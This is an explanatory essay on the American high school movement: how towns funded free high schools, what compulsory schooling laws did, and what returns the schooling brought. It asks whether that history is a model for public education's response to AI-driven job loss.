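# Can mass public education respond to AI the way the high school movement did?

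## What was the high school movement, and why is it compared with AI?

The high school movement was the spread of free public secondary schools across the United States. Communities built schools rapidly from about 1890, and teenagers filled them between 1910 and 1940. The Harvard economists Claudia Goldin and Lawrence Katz compiled many of the figures. In *Mass Secondary Schooling and the State*, they estimate that the share of young Americans in secondary school rose from 18 per cent in 1910 to 71 per cent in 1940, and the share who graduated rose from 9 to 51 per cent.

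Offices and factories of the time increasingly wanted workers who could keep accounts, type and read plans, and the high schools taught many people these skills. Some educators and economists now ask whether the country could respond to artificial intelligence in a similar way, by spending public money on college, short courses or retraining for adults.

### The schools and their pupils

High schools existed well before 1910. Most large American cities had one by the mid-nineteenth century, according to Goldin (1998), in *Egalitarianism and the Returns to Education*, but few children elsewhere lived near one. When Nebraska founded its state university in 1869, the state had only one secondary school. The early schools mainly prepared pupils for college, so they taught a great deal of Latin.

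That changed quickly. In 1900 about half of all high school students took Latin. By 1934 only 16 per cent did, while 17 per cent took typing and 10 per cent bookkeeping, as Goldin (1994) found in *How America Graduated from High School*. Educators began to speak of schooling "for life" rather than "for college". In 1910, 49 per cent of graduates went straight on to some form of higher education, and by 1933 only 25 per cent did, as Goldin and Katz (1999) report in *Human Capital and Social Capital*. The share fell because high school entry had grown so much that most graduates now went to work, not because college entry had declined.

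The graduation rate in these studies is the number of diplomas awarded in a year divided by the number of 17-year-olds. Goldin built it from school records because people tend to overstate their schooling when they recall it. In the 1940 census, the first national one with a question about schooling, 31 per cent of native-born men born in 1910 reported completing twelve years. By Goldin's count, only about 23 per cent could have graduated.

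The change was also more sudden than national averages show. Outside the South, most of the growth came between 1920 and 1935. In the Pacific states, about 10 per cent of young people graduated from high school in 1910 and 60 per cent in 1935. The Great Depression added to the growth by removing jobs that teenagers would otherwise have left school to take. The South lagged for decades, and Black children there had few high schools to attend.

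### Work in the early twentieth century

A third of American workers worked on farms in 1910. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Proportional employment in occupational categories, 1910 and 2000* puts farmers at 15.6 per cent of employment and farm labourers at 17.4 per cent. By 2000 the two groups together had fallen to 1.2 per cent, while clerical workers had risen from 5.2 to 17.4 per cent.

Much of that shift came after 1940, but employers already wanted different skills by the time the high schools filled. Goldin (2001) writes in *Human Capital Century* that big companies and department stores needed secretaries, bookkeepers, stenographers and sales clerks, and that a wave of office machinery around 1910 (typewriters, dictating machines, mechanical calculators) further raised the demand for clerks. Industries that drew on science, such as chemicals and glass, wanted production workers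 who could follow a manual, read a blueprint, solve a simple formula or mix chemicals correctly. As early as 1903, the head of employment at the National Cash Register company said of its factory workers, "we like the boys to have a high school education if possible".

Manufacturers in general were slower to ask for this, and most graduates of the 1910s and 1920s took white-collar jobs. Goldin and Katz estimate that from 1890 to 1920, the ordinary office jobs in which high school graduates clustered paid about twice as much as jobs held by people without a high school education.

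### The gap with Europe

Other rich countries had the same machines and offices but for a long time did much less to expand secondary schooling. In 1930, full-time schools in Britain, France, Germany and Sweden enrolled no more than 20 per cent of 15- to 18-year-olds, and probably under 15 per cent. The American Midwest enrolled around 60 per cent of its high-school-age youth with about the same income per head as Britain, so national wealth cannot fully explain the difference.

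Goldin, Katz and colleagues (2009) calculate in *Why the United States Led in Education* that by the mid-1950s the United States was 35 years ahead of the United Kingdom in the schooling of 14- to 17-year-olds. Two laws from 1944 illustrate this gap. The American GI Bill paid for veterans to go to college, which made sense because the average soldier had already finished high school. Britain's Education Act of the same year guaranteed young people a publicly funded secondary education.

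Part of the gap in enrollment came from a difference in the type of schooling. Several European countries in the 1950s come close to the American figure if one counts teenagers who attended technical schools for a few hours or days a week alongside a job. Europeans tended to train teenagers for one trade, while Americans paid for general skills that are useful in many jobs, such as writing and mathematics.

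Goldin explains the American choice with a simple model. A young person can earn something while training as an apprentice in current technology, or can go to school, earn nothing and bear the cost. If the technology stays the same, both later earn the same wage, so the apprentice is better off. If it changes, the one with general schooling adapts and earns more. School is the better choice when the probability of change exceeds the cost of schooling (including lost wages) divided by the extra pay that flexibility brings. The same reasoning applies to moving, since a general education is easier to use elsewhere than a local trade. In the mid-nineteenth century, Americans moved between counties at about six times the rate of people in England and Wales.

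This model is a large part of why the high school movement appeals to people as a precedent for AI. Nobody knows which jobs will exist in fifteen years, and by Goldin's reasoning, that uncertainty favours broad schooling over narrow training. But the model assumes that people with more schooling will earn more after the change.

### The race between education and technology

Economists' standard account of how technology and schooling together shape pay goes back to the Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen. New technology keeps raising employers' demand for educated workers, while schools and colleges keep raising the supply. If demand grows faster, employers compete for the educated workers available, and those workers' pay rises relative to everyone else's. If supply grows faster, the pay gap narrows. Goldin and Katz built a history of American wages around this account.

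The skill premium is how much more workers with a given level of schooling earn than workers with less, and it measures whether education or technology is ahead. A high premium also gives parents a reason to keep a child in school, as when a bookkeeper earns twice what a labourer does. The additional graduates eventually bring the premium down.

Goldin and Katz, in *The Race between Education and Technology*, find that American pay followed this pattern over the long run. The growth in supply that began with the high school movement did much to narrow wage gaps between 1915 and 1980. After 1980, the supply of college-educated workers grew more slowly while demand kept rising, and the college premium rose sharply. The account is less certain for this century, and Goldin and Katz themselves said in 2020, in *Extending Race between Education and Technology*, that it needs additions to explain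 recent decades.

The pay premium for graduates can fall because graduates become plentiful or because employers stop wanting them, and the difference matters a great deal for AI. Between the wars it fell for the first reason, while employers kept hiring graduates. To tell the two causes apart, one has to look at how many educated workers have jobs, and what kind of jobs, as well as at pay.

### The comparison with AI

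People cited the high school movement before they applied it to AI. Education Next's *A New High School Movement Rises* used it to argue for closer ties between schools and employers to address a general "skills gap".

Tim Knowles, president of the Carnegie Foundation for the Advancement of Teaching, made the comparison with AI in a July 2026 *Fortune* commentary, *AI is about to disrupt millions of jobs*. Knowles starts from a forecast by the investor Carson Block that AI could eliminate 15 per cent of knowledge workers' positions within three years. He answers that the country has faced such a disruption before, and that the one now coming is "no smaller". Farm work fell from a third of American employment to 8 per cent in fifty years. Drawing on Byron Auguste, an economist who founded the organisation Opportunity@Work, Knowles recounts that states responded with compulsory education laws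 and that the number of high schools grew by an average of one a day for thirty years, which would be about 11,000 schools.

Knowles is right about the scale, but parts of the story need correcting. According to Goldin, more than half of all public secondary schools in 1934 had a single room. Compulsory attendance laws played only a minor part. More importantly, Knowles says the country built schools in response to losing farm jobs, whereas Goldin says students were drawn mainly by office and factory jobs that already existed, paid well and were short of applicants. The students were also teenagers rather than farmhands who had lost their jobs. A town that opened a commercial course in 1915 knew roughly what its graduates would do next, which is much harder to know for a course that opens in 2026.

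Knowles's own example is also more modest than the high school movement. Alabama has asked for a waiver from parts of the federal schools law so that it can assess every student's readiness for work as well as for college. Students would have to interpret data and work through complicated real-world documents, as well as solve quadratic equations. This may be a good idea, but it would change what existing schools test, whereas the high school movement added a whole stage of education to ordinary lives. The nearest equivalent today would be a stage after high school or in the middle of a career.

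Matt Barnum, ideas editor at the education news site Chalkbeat, is more doubtful that the old pattern will hold. In *For generations, more schooling meant better jobs*, he points out that for a century machines took over farm, factory and other middle-income work while demand grew for people with more education. Each generation stayed in school longer than the last, and the whole system now depends on the expectation that more schooling leads to better pay. But generative AI can do research, writing and analysis, the work that the extra schooling led to. Barnum cites an experiment in which people with more and less education worked on a problem like those they might face in a job. The more educated group did much better without AI, but its lead shrank substantially when both groups used it.

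That experiment measured performance on one exercise, not wages, and Barnum does not claim it showed more. Educated workers may turn out to be the best users of AI, or AI may create some white-collar jobs as it removes others.

Katz (2025), in *Beyond the Race between Education and Technology*, written for the Jackson Hole meeting of central bankers, divides the history into eras by the kind of expertise in demand. Factories made artisans' skills less valuable and raised demand for what Katz calls mass expertise, which high schools could teach to most people. Computers then reduced the need for routine clerical and production work, much of it done by high school graduates, and shifted demand towards "elite expertise", which required college or more. Katz leaves open which kinds of expertise AI will erode, strengthen or newly require. If AI raises demand for skills that most people can learn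 in school, as factories did, expanding mass schooling is an obvious response. If it erodes elite expertise without creating demand for other teachable skills, more of the same schooling would be an expensive mistake.

Economists have assumed, mostly without saying so, that no matter how disruptive a technology is, education survives it and remains how the next generation adapts. *Can the Recovery Mechanism Survive AI?* (2026) questions that assumption.

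### What the comparison depends on

Goldin lists what mass schooling required in the twentieth century, including taxpayers who would pay for other people's children, families who would send theirs, and businesses that believed schooling mattered to them. Two further requirements, on earnings and on timing, matter at least as much for AI. A new public investment could do what the high schools did only if all five of these hold:

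1. The public will pay. High school was expensive: four years of it cost as much as the first eight years of schooling put together. Local taxpayers bore most of that.
2. People will enrol. Free tuition does not cover the opportunity cost, which is the pay a student gives up by studying. In 1924 Idaho graduated more than 35 per cent of its youth and New Jersey just 20 per cent, and Goldin attributes the gap mainly to New Jersey's factory jobs, which gave teenagers more to give up. An adult with rent to pay usually gives up more still.
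3. The training raises earnings. A year of high school in Iowa in 1915 added about 12 per cent to income, and school superintendents used the financial return to argue for new schools. A modern course has to show a gain of its own.
4. It arrives in time. Graduation took thirty years to go from 9 to 51 per cent, and even then most older workers had never been to high school. Block's forecast for AI was three years.
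5. Employers still want the skills when the students finish. In 1910 this was the safest part of the bet, because the typewriter needed a typist.

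## How did towns and states come to build and pay for free high schools?

Free high schools grew out of free elementary schools. When a farm town in Iowa or Nebraska debated whether to build a high school, its taxpayers had usually been paying for years to send other people's children to elementary school. They had to decide whether to keep paying after a child turned fourteen, at a much higher cost per pupil and to benefit fewer families.

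### The common schools

In the early republic most children who went to school attended a common school, which a township or rural district maintained for everyone who lived there. Common schools were public but often not free. According to *The “Virtues” of the Past* (Goldin and Katz, 2003), the community usually paid for a certain number of days each year out of local taxes and state funds from land sales. Parents paid for any additional days they wanted through a tuition charge called a "rate bill". In New York, rate bills covered half of teachers' salaries between 1828 and 1868.

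Towns could not levy a school tax until their state allowed it, as Connecticut did in 1794 and New Jersey in 1829. Reformers, most famously Horace Mann of the Massachusetts Board of Education, then campaigned to end rate bills, the fees that schools charged parents. Massachusetts had already ended its rate bills in 1826. Ohio followed in 1853, New York in 1867 and New Jersey in 1871, and the South had free schools by the end of the 1870s, at least in law.

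These state laws were less decisive than they look, because local people had often acted first. New York City dropped its rate bill in 1832, 35 years before the state did, and many other cities also moved early. In 1840 about 69 per cent of people aged 5 to 19 were enrolled in school both in New York, which still had rate bills, and in Massachusetts, which did not. Goldin and Katz infer that many New York districts were already paying for a good part of the school year themselves. Roughly the same thing happened later with high schools, as local people acted first and the state then made everyone else catch up.

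### The right to tax for a high school

Boston opened a public high school in 1821, Philadelphia in 1838 and New York City in 1848. Elsewhere, parents who wanted more than a common school education for a child had to pay for an academy, a private school that in many cases took boarders. A year's tuition was about 5 per cent of a craftsman's annual income. By Goldin and Katz's best estimate, 13.5 per cent of young people of the right age outside the South attended an academy in 1850, so a fair number of families wanted secondary schooling before their towns offered it free. Most academies closed once a public high school opened nearby.

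Many taxpayers thought parents should keep paying for high school. A common school taught every child to read, which arguably helped the whole town, but a high school would serve only the few families who could do without a teenager's wages. Early supporters replied that high schools trained teachers for the common schools. Starting in 1858, Iowa offered scholarships to high school students who promised to teach.

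Opponents also raised a legal objection. State laws let districts tax for common schools, but it was unclear whether districts could also tax for high schools. Taxpayers in several states sued over the question in the 1860s and 1870s. In the best-known case, Charles Stuart and other residents of Kalamazoo, Michigan, sued their school district for spending tax money on a high school that most children would never attend. The Michigan Supreme Court ruled in 1874 that the district could do so. The decision bound only Michigan, and many districts elsewhere were already taxing for high schools without a court ruling. But according to Goldin and Katz, states stopped questioning districts' power to tax for high schools after Kalamazoo, and opponents had to win at the ballot box instead.

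Towns then built high schools rapidly. In *High Schools and the Uneven Rise in American Opportunity*, Doxey, Karger and Nencka (2026) estimate that the number of towns and cities with a high school rose from about 730 in 1850 to nearly 9,700 in 1900. Growth was fastest between 1880 and 1910. Their estimates are based on a list of every American high school they could find in federal school censuses, accreditation lists and commercial directories.

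The 1850 figure may include some academies, because the list covers private schools as well as public ones and relies partly on founding dates that schools reported decades later. Goldin and Katz cite an older history that counts just over 320 public high schools in 1860. The later growth is very large by either count.

Most of the pupils came after the fastest decades of building, which had ended by 1910. That year, high schools had about 1.06 million pupils, and fewer than one young person in ten graduated. Doxey and colleagues find that attendance among older teenagers rose soon after a town opened its first high school and kept rising for at least two decades. Some of the surge in enrollment after 1910 was therefore in schools that had opened with spare room, though towns also enlarged their schools and added new ones.

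### Who paid, and how much

School districts did most of the taxing and spending. The United States had almost 130,000 districts in 1932, when federal officials first counted them, including about 5,000 in Iowa. Most were tiny, and only about a fifth contained a high school. Iowa's districts seem to have set their own tax rates within limits in state law, and counties collected the money for them. Voters had the final say, usually at a district meeting or through the school board they elected.

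The tax fell mainly on land and buildings. This suited small governments because owners could not move their property to the next township to avoid the tax, as they could with most other kinds of wealth. Good schools also tended to raise local property prices, which brought in more money at the same tax rate.

High schools put a heavy burden on this tax. The federal Bureau of Education put the average cost of a pupil in 1918 at $31.65 in elementary school and $84.48 in high school. The gap is this wide partly because the states that spent the most on schools also had the most high school pupils. At $84.48 each, forty high school pupils cost a district almost $3,400 a year.

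State and local spending on elementary and secondary schools rose from 0.9 per cent of income in 1910 to about 4.5 per cent in 1970, according to Goldin and Katz. More than half of the increase took place by 1925, which implies that the share at least tripled in fifteen years, to 2.7 per cent or more. The Pacific states and the western Midwest were spending more than 3 per cent by the early 1920s. In many places, the growth in high school attendance was the largest single reason for the increase. Longer school years and higher teachers' salaries also contributed.

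Little of the money came from the states and the federal government, which together supplied 16 per cent of school spending in 1925. The federal share was below half of one per cent. Some states gave grants to poor districts for salaries, buildings or transport, and many offered money to small districts that agreed to merge. States also set standards for what counted as a high school, and some required the state university to admit graduates of schools that met them.

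State grants did not always lead to more spending on schools. Schmick and Shertzer (2019), in *The Impact of Early Investments in Urban School Systems*, collected accounts for 385 city school systems. In 1930 city governments supplied about 85 per cent of the revenue and states just over 10 per cent. Several states had sharply increased their grants after the First World War, so they compared cities in those states with cities elsewhere, before and after the change. The grants added $4.53 per pupil, but the cities cut their own contribution by $4.82, and total spending did not change.

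That result comes from cities, which could afford to run schools without help. A poor rural district may well have spent a grant on something it would otherwise have gone without. But early grants often went to rich and poor districts alike, as a flat sum per district, classroom or pupil. States began to adopt "foundation" programmes only after a 1923 report on New York's school finances. These programmes set a minimum revenue per pupil and made up the difference where a district's taxes fell short. They were widespread by 1940, when the high school movement was nearly over.

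### Districts with no high school

By Doxey and colleagues' count, the share of young Americans living in a town with a high school rose from 17 per cent in 1850 to only 46 per cent in 1910. Many of the rest lived in farming districts too small to support a high school. Some teenagers lodged with relatives in town to attend one, and some families moved to town when their eldest child finished common school.

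States responded mainly with free tuition laws, which let any young person attend a high school in another district and made the home district pay. Nebraska passed the first in 1895, but it was unconstitutional, and the legislature didn't enact a valid one until 1907, after three more attempts. Iowa passed its law in 1913, also after numerous attempts. By the mid-1920s nearly every state with a large rural population had one.

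Before these laws, rural voters who refused to build a high school saved their district the whole cost. Afterwards, the district had to pay for its teenagers to attend school in another town. Goldin and Katz report that high schools then multiplied across Iowa, because taxpayers who had to pay tuition might as well have a school of their own. The laws got schools built at almost no cost to the state.

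### Where high schools spread first

Farm states led the high school movement after 1910, even though big cities had the offices, the money and the first high schools. New England still had the highest graduation rates in 1910. By 1928 the highest rates were in a band of states that Goldin and Katz call the "education belt", which ran from the Pacific through Utah, Colorado, Nebraska, Kansas and Iowa to Indiana. New England, separate from this band, also had high rates.

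Within the states outside the South, the smallest towns did best. Goldin and Katz used individual census records to work out how many 16- and 17-year-olds had attended school during the year and reported no job:

| Size of place | 1910 | 1920 |
|---|---|---|
| Village under 1,000 people | 48% | not available |
| 1,000 to 2,500 | 46% | 47% |
| 2,500 to 10,000 | 38% | 42% |
| 10,000 to 25,000 | 37% | 35% |
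| 25,000 to 100,000 | 32% | 36% |
| 100,000 to 500,000 | 29% | 34% |
| 500,000 or more | 21% | 28% |

In the open country outside any town or village, school attendance was 36 per cent in 1910, lower than in the villages but well above the big cities. All of these figures overstate high school attendance, because a single day in any kind of school was enough to count and many rural teenagers of that age were still in common schools.

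Goldin and Katz therefore turned to Iowa, whose 1915 state census recorded schooling in more detail. The share of people aged 10 to 20 who had ever attended high school ranged from 11 per cent in the lowest of Iowa's 99 counties to 31 per cent in the highest. The share was highest in counties where many people lived in towns of fewer than 1,700. After allowing for wealth, farm income and the make-up of the population, they found that the effect of living in the smallest towns was still 10 percentage points higher than that of living in the largest cities.

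In regressions on the graduation rates of all 48 states in 1910 and 1928, rates were higher in wealthier states and lower in those with more manufacturing. They were also lower in states with more Catholics, even though the figures include private school graduates. Goldin (1998), in *America's Graduation from High School*, likewise found that the early leaders had more wealth, more evenly spread wealth and less manufacturing.

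No good statistics existed on how evenly a state's wealth was spread, so Goldin and Katz used car ownership as a proxy. A few very rich people can raise a state's average wealth without adding many cars, but a state where most farmers are comfortable has a lot of them. Cars per head had a larger effect on graduation in 1928 than anything else they tried, even with average wealth in the same regression. Ten more cars per hundred people were associated with a graduation rate almost 6 percentage points higher, when the average state's rate was 29 per cent. California, Nevada, Kansas, Nebraska and Iowa had the most cars per head.

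Goldin and Katz explain this pattern with social capital, meaning the ties in a community that make people willing to pay for something they will not all use. High schools were especially at risk of being voted down where incomes were unequal. Poor families could not spare a teenager's wages, so they gained nothing from the school, and rich families could pay for a private one. These two groups could outvote the middle-income families who wanted a public high school. In towns where households had fairly similar incomes, middle-income families made up most of the electorate.

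This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for where schools spread. Forty-eight states is a small sample, and the Catholic, immigrant and urban shares of the population rose and fell together, so the regressions cannot clearly separate the effect of religion from that of city life. Goldin and Katz also tested the number of church congregations per head in each Iowa county as a measure of community life, but it explained only a little of the gap between small towns and cities in the share of people who had ever attended high school. Another possibility they raise is that teenagers in small towns had nothing else to do for much of the year. Farms and factories both employed teenagers, and a town of 1,500 people often had neither. If that is the reason, small-town teenagers gave up the least by attending school, and their towns' solidarity mattered less.

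Public support for schools that depended on similarity among residents also had limits. In the South, many public high schools excluded Black children, and even white teenagers graduated at rates below the national average.

### Why older taxpayers agreed

High schools needed votes from people who had no children to send. Iowa's school officials had an argument for each kind of reluctant taxpayer. In their report for 1912–13, they suggested reminding a landlord who lived in town that he could one day advertise his farm with "free transportation to a good graded school". They told childless residents that in old age they would have to rely on someone now in the public schools, and that they could not know who.

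Supporters of high schools rarely argued that democracy needed educated voters, which had been a standard case for the common schools.

Goldin and Katz describe the appeal to older people as a loan between generations. Parents have to pay for schooling before their earnings peak, and a bank would not normally lend against a child's future wages. A town could get round this by taxing everybody. Older residents in effect lent money to young parents through the property tax, and those parents repaid it later by paying for the next generation's schooling. People had to expect their neighbours to keep the arrangement going, so it worked best in stable places. Residents also wanted young families to stay, and one reason the Iowa officials gave for rural high schools was that they would "stop the drift of the population to the cities".

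Taxpayers funded high schools even though the schooling made it easier for young people to leave. In much of the Great Plains, high schools prepared many students for lives elsewhere, and those students did not return. The taxpayers who stayed either cared about the children for their own sake or did not foresee how many would leave.

The state regressions give the loan theory some support. In 1910, states with a larger share of people over 64 had clearly higher graduation rates, the opposite of what one would expect if older voters resisted school taxes. But the link was much less certain in 1928, and graduation rates grew more slowly over those eighteen years in states that had a larger share of older people in 1910, other things equal. Goldin and Katz also cite research on the late twentieth century that found school spending grew more slowly where the older population grew faster. Older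 people's support seems to have depended on the time and place.

Schmick and Shertzer attribute some of the growth in city school spending to panic about German immigrants during and after the First World War. Spending per pupil in the 385 cities they studied rose by 73 per cent between 1916 and 1924, from about $82 to $142 in 1930 dollars. City leaders hoped that schools would turn immigrants' children into loyal Americans, and reformers used the panic to get school budgets approved. In 1918, cities with an above-average share of Germans spent about 17 per cent more per pupil than the others, and by 1924 they spent 34 per cent more. These cities did not increase their spending on police, fire services or sewers in the same way, so greater wealth alone does not explain the rise in school spending. The budgets covered elementary schools as well as high schools, and much of the extra money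 went on buildings.

### What the schools taught

Early high schools had little guidance on what to teach and few suitable textbooks. The oldest model was the Latin grammar school, such as the one Boston founded in 1635 to prepare boys for college. Boston's 1821 high school was an alternative for boys who were not going to college, and it taught mathematics, languages and applied science. Many academies offered more practical training, teaching bookkeeping, surveying or navigation to anyone who would pay.

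By the late nineteenth century, many public high schools offered both a classical track, which prepared pupils for college, and a separate practical track, which taught applied mathematics and science for jobs in new industries. The split was so firm that some government reports gave separate counts for the two groups.

In 1892 the National Education Association convened a group of educators known as the Committee of Ten. The committee criticised the two-track system and recommended a single four-year course in which all pupils would study theoretical and applied subjects and take English, civics and mathematics every year. Educators across the country read its reports, which Doxey and colleagues credit with helping to standardise the high school.

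Accreditation also gave small towns that wanted their diplomas to count good reason to teach much the same core as everybody else. State universities accepted diplomas from high schools that met certain standards, commonly four years of study and a minimum amount of mathematics, English and history.

Even pupils who took typing or bookkeeping learned general skills, since they usually studied English and mathematics as well, in the same building as classmates bound for college. Few schools had formal links with a particular employer or trade union. Vocational courses became more common over time, and after 1900 many of the high schools open to Black pupils concentrated on farming and mechanical trades and offered little academic work.

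The schools were also unusually easy to get into and stay in. European countries generally used examinations to select pupils for public secondary schools, and in Prussia and France pupils had to pass a demanding state examination to go on to university. American schools often let pupils move up even if they had done badly in earlier grades. They also took girls, and in 1891 all but 42 of 628 American cities in a national survey taught girls and boys together in every grade, which astonished European visitors. The leniency suited a system that needed a large share of local families to find the school useful, though some educators now see it as a failure to keep up standards.

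### Did compulsory schooling laws fill the high schools?

Many people assume that teenagers went to high school because the law made them, and the historian David Tyack and others gave compulsory schooling laws much of the credit. Massachusetts passed the first of these laws in 1852 and Mississippi the last in 1918, and states did tighten them just as high schools filled.

The wording of the attendance laws gives a reason to doubt that they caused the growth in high school enrollment. A typical state law in the 1920s required attendance from age seven to sixteen, but it excused anyone who had completed the eight years of school that came before high school. A fourteen-year-old with a job could leave after six years. Between 1925 and 1934, only two states had laws that would have forced a pupil into high school. Legislators mainly wanted teenagers in school or at work rather than hanging about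 the streets.

Goldin and Katz tested the effect directly. They coded the laws of all 48 states from 1910 to 1939 and compared them with high school enrolment every two years up to 1938. Their method asks whether enrolment rose faster than usual in a state after it tightened its laws, once one subtracts the trend common to all states and allows for differences in wealth, manufacturing and population. They looked at three kinds of law:

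- **Compulsory attendance.** An extra required year had no detectable effect on high school enrolment.
- **Child labour.** An extra year of schooling or age before a teenager could get a work permit raised enrolment by about half a percentage point.
- **Continuation schools.** These laws made young workers attend part-time classes, usually for four to eight hours a week during working hours, which made them more of a nuisance to employ. They raised enrolment by 2.7 points.

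Together, changes in the laws account for 3.4 points of a 50-point rise in enrolment, or 6 to 7 per cent, according to the 2011 version of Goldin and Katz's paper. Their 2003 working paper put the share at 5 per cent at most. A separate check using the years of school people reported completing in the 1960 census also gives about 6 per cent. The spread of car ownership, which they use as a stand-in for family prosperity, accounts for 21 points, but the measure is crude and the figure is only a rough estimate.

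The estimate of 6 or 7 per cent could be too high or too low. States may have passed stricter laws because attendance was already rising, which would make it too high. It could be too low because subtracting the national trend also removes the effect of anything that made the laws work better everywhere at once, such as the decline of farm work, where the rules were hard to apply. Goldin and Katz also had no good measure of enforcement. They found that every state required some kind of school census by 1928, which helped officials spot truants, but most states with a compulsory law had required one by 1913.

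Other economists have found larger effects, though mostly on a different question. In *Compulsory Attendance Laws and Nineteenth Century Schooling*, Clay, Lingwall and Stephens estimate that attendance laws raised enrolment among white children outside the South by 2 to 4 per cent in 1880–1900 and 1900–1920. In *Do Schooling Laws Matter?* (2012), they find that laws passed after 1890 had significant effects on enrolment and attendance, and raised wages for the men affected. These findings challenge the view that the laws did nothing. But they also conclude that the laws raised education among white men at the bottom of the distribution, where a gain could mean that a boy finished the eighth grade instead of leaving after the fifth, without entering high school.

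Lleras-Muney, in *Were Compulsory Attendance and Child Labor Laws Effective?*, studied people who turned fourteen between 1915 and 1939 and reports that one more legally required year raised educational attainment by about 5 per cent. Her result is closer to Goldin and Katz's than that figure suggests. They give her main estimate as 0.05 of a year of schooling, and their own is 0.04 when they restrict their sample to match hers.

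In *Intergenerational Persistence in the Effects of Compulsory Schooling in the US*, Galama, Munteanu and Thom (2024) linked census records from 1880 to 1940 and found that each year a parent spent under compulsory schooling laws added about 0.015 years to their children's schooling, or less than three days of a normal school year. The average effect on the parents' own schooling was even smaller.

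Compulsion did work in Britain, where the Education Act of 1944 led to the school leaving age rising from fourteen to fifteen in 1947. The share of pupils who left at fourteen fell from 57 per cent in 1945 to under 10 per cent in 1948. According to Goldin and Katz, compulsion had more effect in Britain than in the United States because the British law also committed the government to provide teachers and classrooms, without which many fourteen-year-olds would have had no school place. Most American teenagers whom the compulsory schooling laws could have affected already had a free high school to attend.

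## Did the high schools pay off, and for whom?

The federal census did not record earnings until 1940, when the high school movement was nearly over. Iowa's 1915 state census recorded both earnings and schooling, and it is the best evidence of what a high school education was worth when towns were deciding whether to pay for one.

### Earnings in Iowa

County assessors visited every household and recorded each person's 1914 income, occupation and years in each kind of school on a card. Goldin and Katz (1999), in *Education and Income in the Early 20th Century*, sampled almost 60,000 of these cards, from Davenport, Des Moines, Dubuque and ten counties with no large city. About 4 per cent of people in the city sample and 7 per cent in the rural sample did not report an income, far fewer than in modern surveys.

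Goldin and Katz then estimated how much more people earned for each extra year in each kind of school, after allowing for race, birthplace and years of working experience:

| One more year of | Men 18–65 | Men 18–34 | Men in farming, 18–65 | Unmarried women 18–34 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common school (ungraded, mostly rural) | 4% | 5% | 4% | 1% |
| Grammar school (graded, mostly in towns) | 5% | 7% | 2% | 5% |
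| High school | 10% | 12% | 11% | 10% |
| College | 10% | 15% | 13% | 15% |

For all men, the return to a year of high school rises to 11 per cent if one counts only the first four years, because a fifth year brought no gain. At that rate, a man with four years of high school earned about 55 per cent more than one with none. Outside farming, staying in a common or grammar school past the ninth year added almost nothing to earnings. Goldin and Katz think most pupils who stayed that long were repeating a grade.

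Part of the gain came from getting white-collar jobs. Among men with only a common or grammar school education, 12 per cent had such jobs, against 58 per cent of high school graduates. For women the figures were 29 and 85 per cent. But Goldin and Katz found that among men in the same detailed occupation, each year of high school was still associated with about 5 per cent more pay, roughly half of the full return. Young blue-collar workers earned 9 per cent more for each year of high school. Those who had attended were more often electricians or machinists and less often labourers.

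The return to education in farming matters because farmers paid much of the tax. The estimate could be too high if better-educated farmers had also inherited more land, and the census cards do not show whether they had. Goldin and Katz therefore compared Iowa's 99 counties, allowing for acreage, machinery and soil. In 1915, counties where the share of adults with some high school or college was 4.3 percentage points higher produced crops worth 5.6 per cent more per farm. Crop values also tended to grow faster in counties where education rose faster over the following decade.

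A rough calculation suggests why a farm town might have thought high school a good investment. In the published version of the study, Goldin and Katz (2000) give the average income that Iowa farmers reported as $1,048. Eleven per cent of that is about $115 a year for the rest of a working life, while keeping one pupil in high school for a year cost an average of $84 in 1918. The calculation leaves out the wages the teenager gave up, and a town did not collect the return if its graduates moved away.

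### Would the graduates have earned more anyway?

The Iowa figures compare people who went to high school with people who did not, and the two groups differed in other ways. In 1915, 48 per cent of white-collar workers' children aged 15 to 18 were in high school, against 27 per cent of blue-collar workers' children and 15 per cent of farmers' children. The white-collar children might have done well without high school. Teenagers who stayed in school may also have been cleverer or more diligent to begin with, and the Iowa sample includes no test scores.

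Goldin and Katz argue that this bias was probably modest. Allowing for church membership, national origin and parents' birthplace hardly changed the results, though these are weak measures of how well connected a family was. Most pupils in Iowa's high schools came from homes headed by someone who had neither graduated from high school nor held a white-collar job. Many teenagers did not attend because they lived too far from a school, which has little to do with ability. Goldin and Katz also point to later research on people who got more schooling because of a change in the law or because they lived near a college. Those studies generally found gains at least as large as those found by simply comparing earnings.

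The figure for women is also limited, because it covers only unmarried women with earnings, and many women of the time stopped paid work when they married. A gain of 10 per cent a year was worth much less to someone who worked five years than to someone who worked forty.

### What changed when a town opened a high school

Doxey and colleagues address selection differently. They compare children who had a high school open near their home with children who did not, regardless of who chose to attend.

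One way to measure a high school's effect is to compare children born in the same year and county, some who lived within half a mile of a town that opened a high school and others who lived more than three miles from the nearest one. Towns that built high schools were larger and richer, so the two groups might have had different prospects even without the school. But if the gap between the two places was steady among people who were already 25 or older when the school opened, and widened only among those young enough to attend, the school is the likely cause.

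To make this comparison across thousands of towns, Doxey and colleagues matched their list of high schools to census records of children aged 10 to 18 between 1850 and 1930. They then looked for the same people in later censuses, when they were in their twenties and thirties. Earlier researchers had struggled to trace women, who usually changed their names when they married. Doxey and colleagues used links between censuses that other researchers had built largely from family trees on a genealogy website.

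School attendance at ages 17 and 18 rose by about 3 percentage points soon after a high school opened, and by about 10 points two decades later, an increase of 28 per cent on attendance in 1870. The rise averaged between 5 and 6 points over the whole period after opening. Attendance did not rise among children aged 11 to 14, which makes it unlikely that these towns had just become keener on education. Almost all the extra pupils were teenagers who reported no job.

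Several checks supported the result. The effect disappeared when Doxey and colleagues replaced each town's real distance from a high school with a random one. The original pattern largely remained when they compared early builders with towns that built a high school 21 years later.

Women gained the most. A nearby high school raised the share of women aged 20 to 28 who were in the labour force by 4.9 percentage points on average, from a base of about 27 per cent in 1880. Two decades after a school opened, the share working as clerks was about 4 points higher; almost no women had been clerks in 1860. More women also became teachers. Women with a high school nearby married and had children later, and the effect on their employment shrank by about a third once they reached their thirties. Many employers, including in teaching and office work, refused to keep married women on.

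For men, the main change was in the kind of job they held. They became more likely to work as clerks (by about 2 percentage points) and to enter a profession. Slightly fewer men were in the labour force in their early twenties, apparently because more were at college, but the difference was gone by age 27. Both sexes were also about 2.5 points more likely to live at least 50 miles from their childhood home.

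Doxey and colleagues find little effect on the incomes of men in their twenties, which seems to conflict with an 11 per cent return in Iowa. The results differ partly because most censuses before 1940 have no income data, so Doxey and colleagues assigned each person the typical 1950 income for their occupation. That measure misses the extra pay a machinist earned because he could read a blueprint, and about half of the Iowa return came from such pay differences within occupations. They also averaged over all the children in a town, including the many who never went to the high school.

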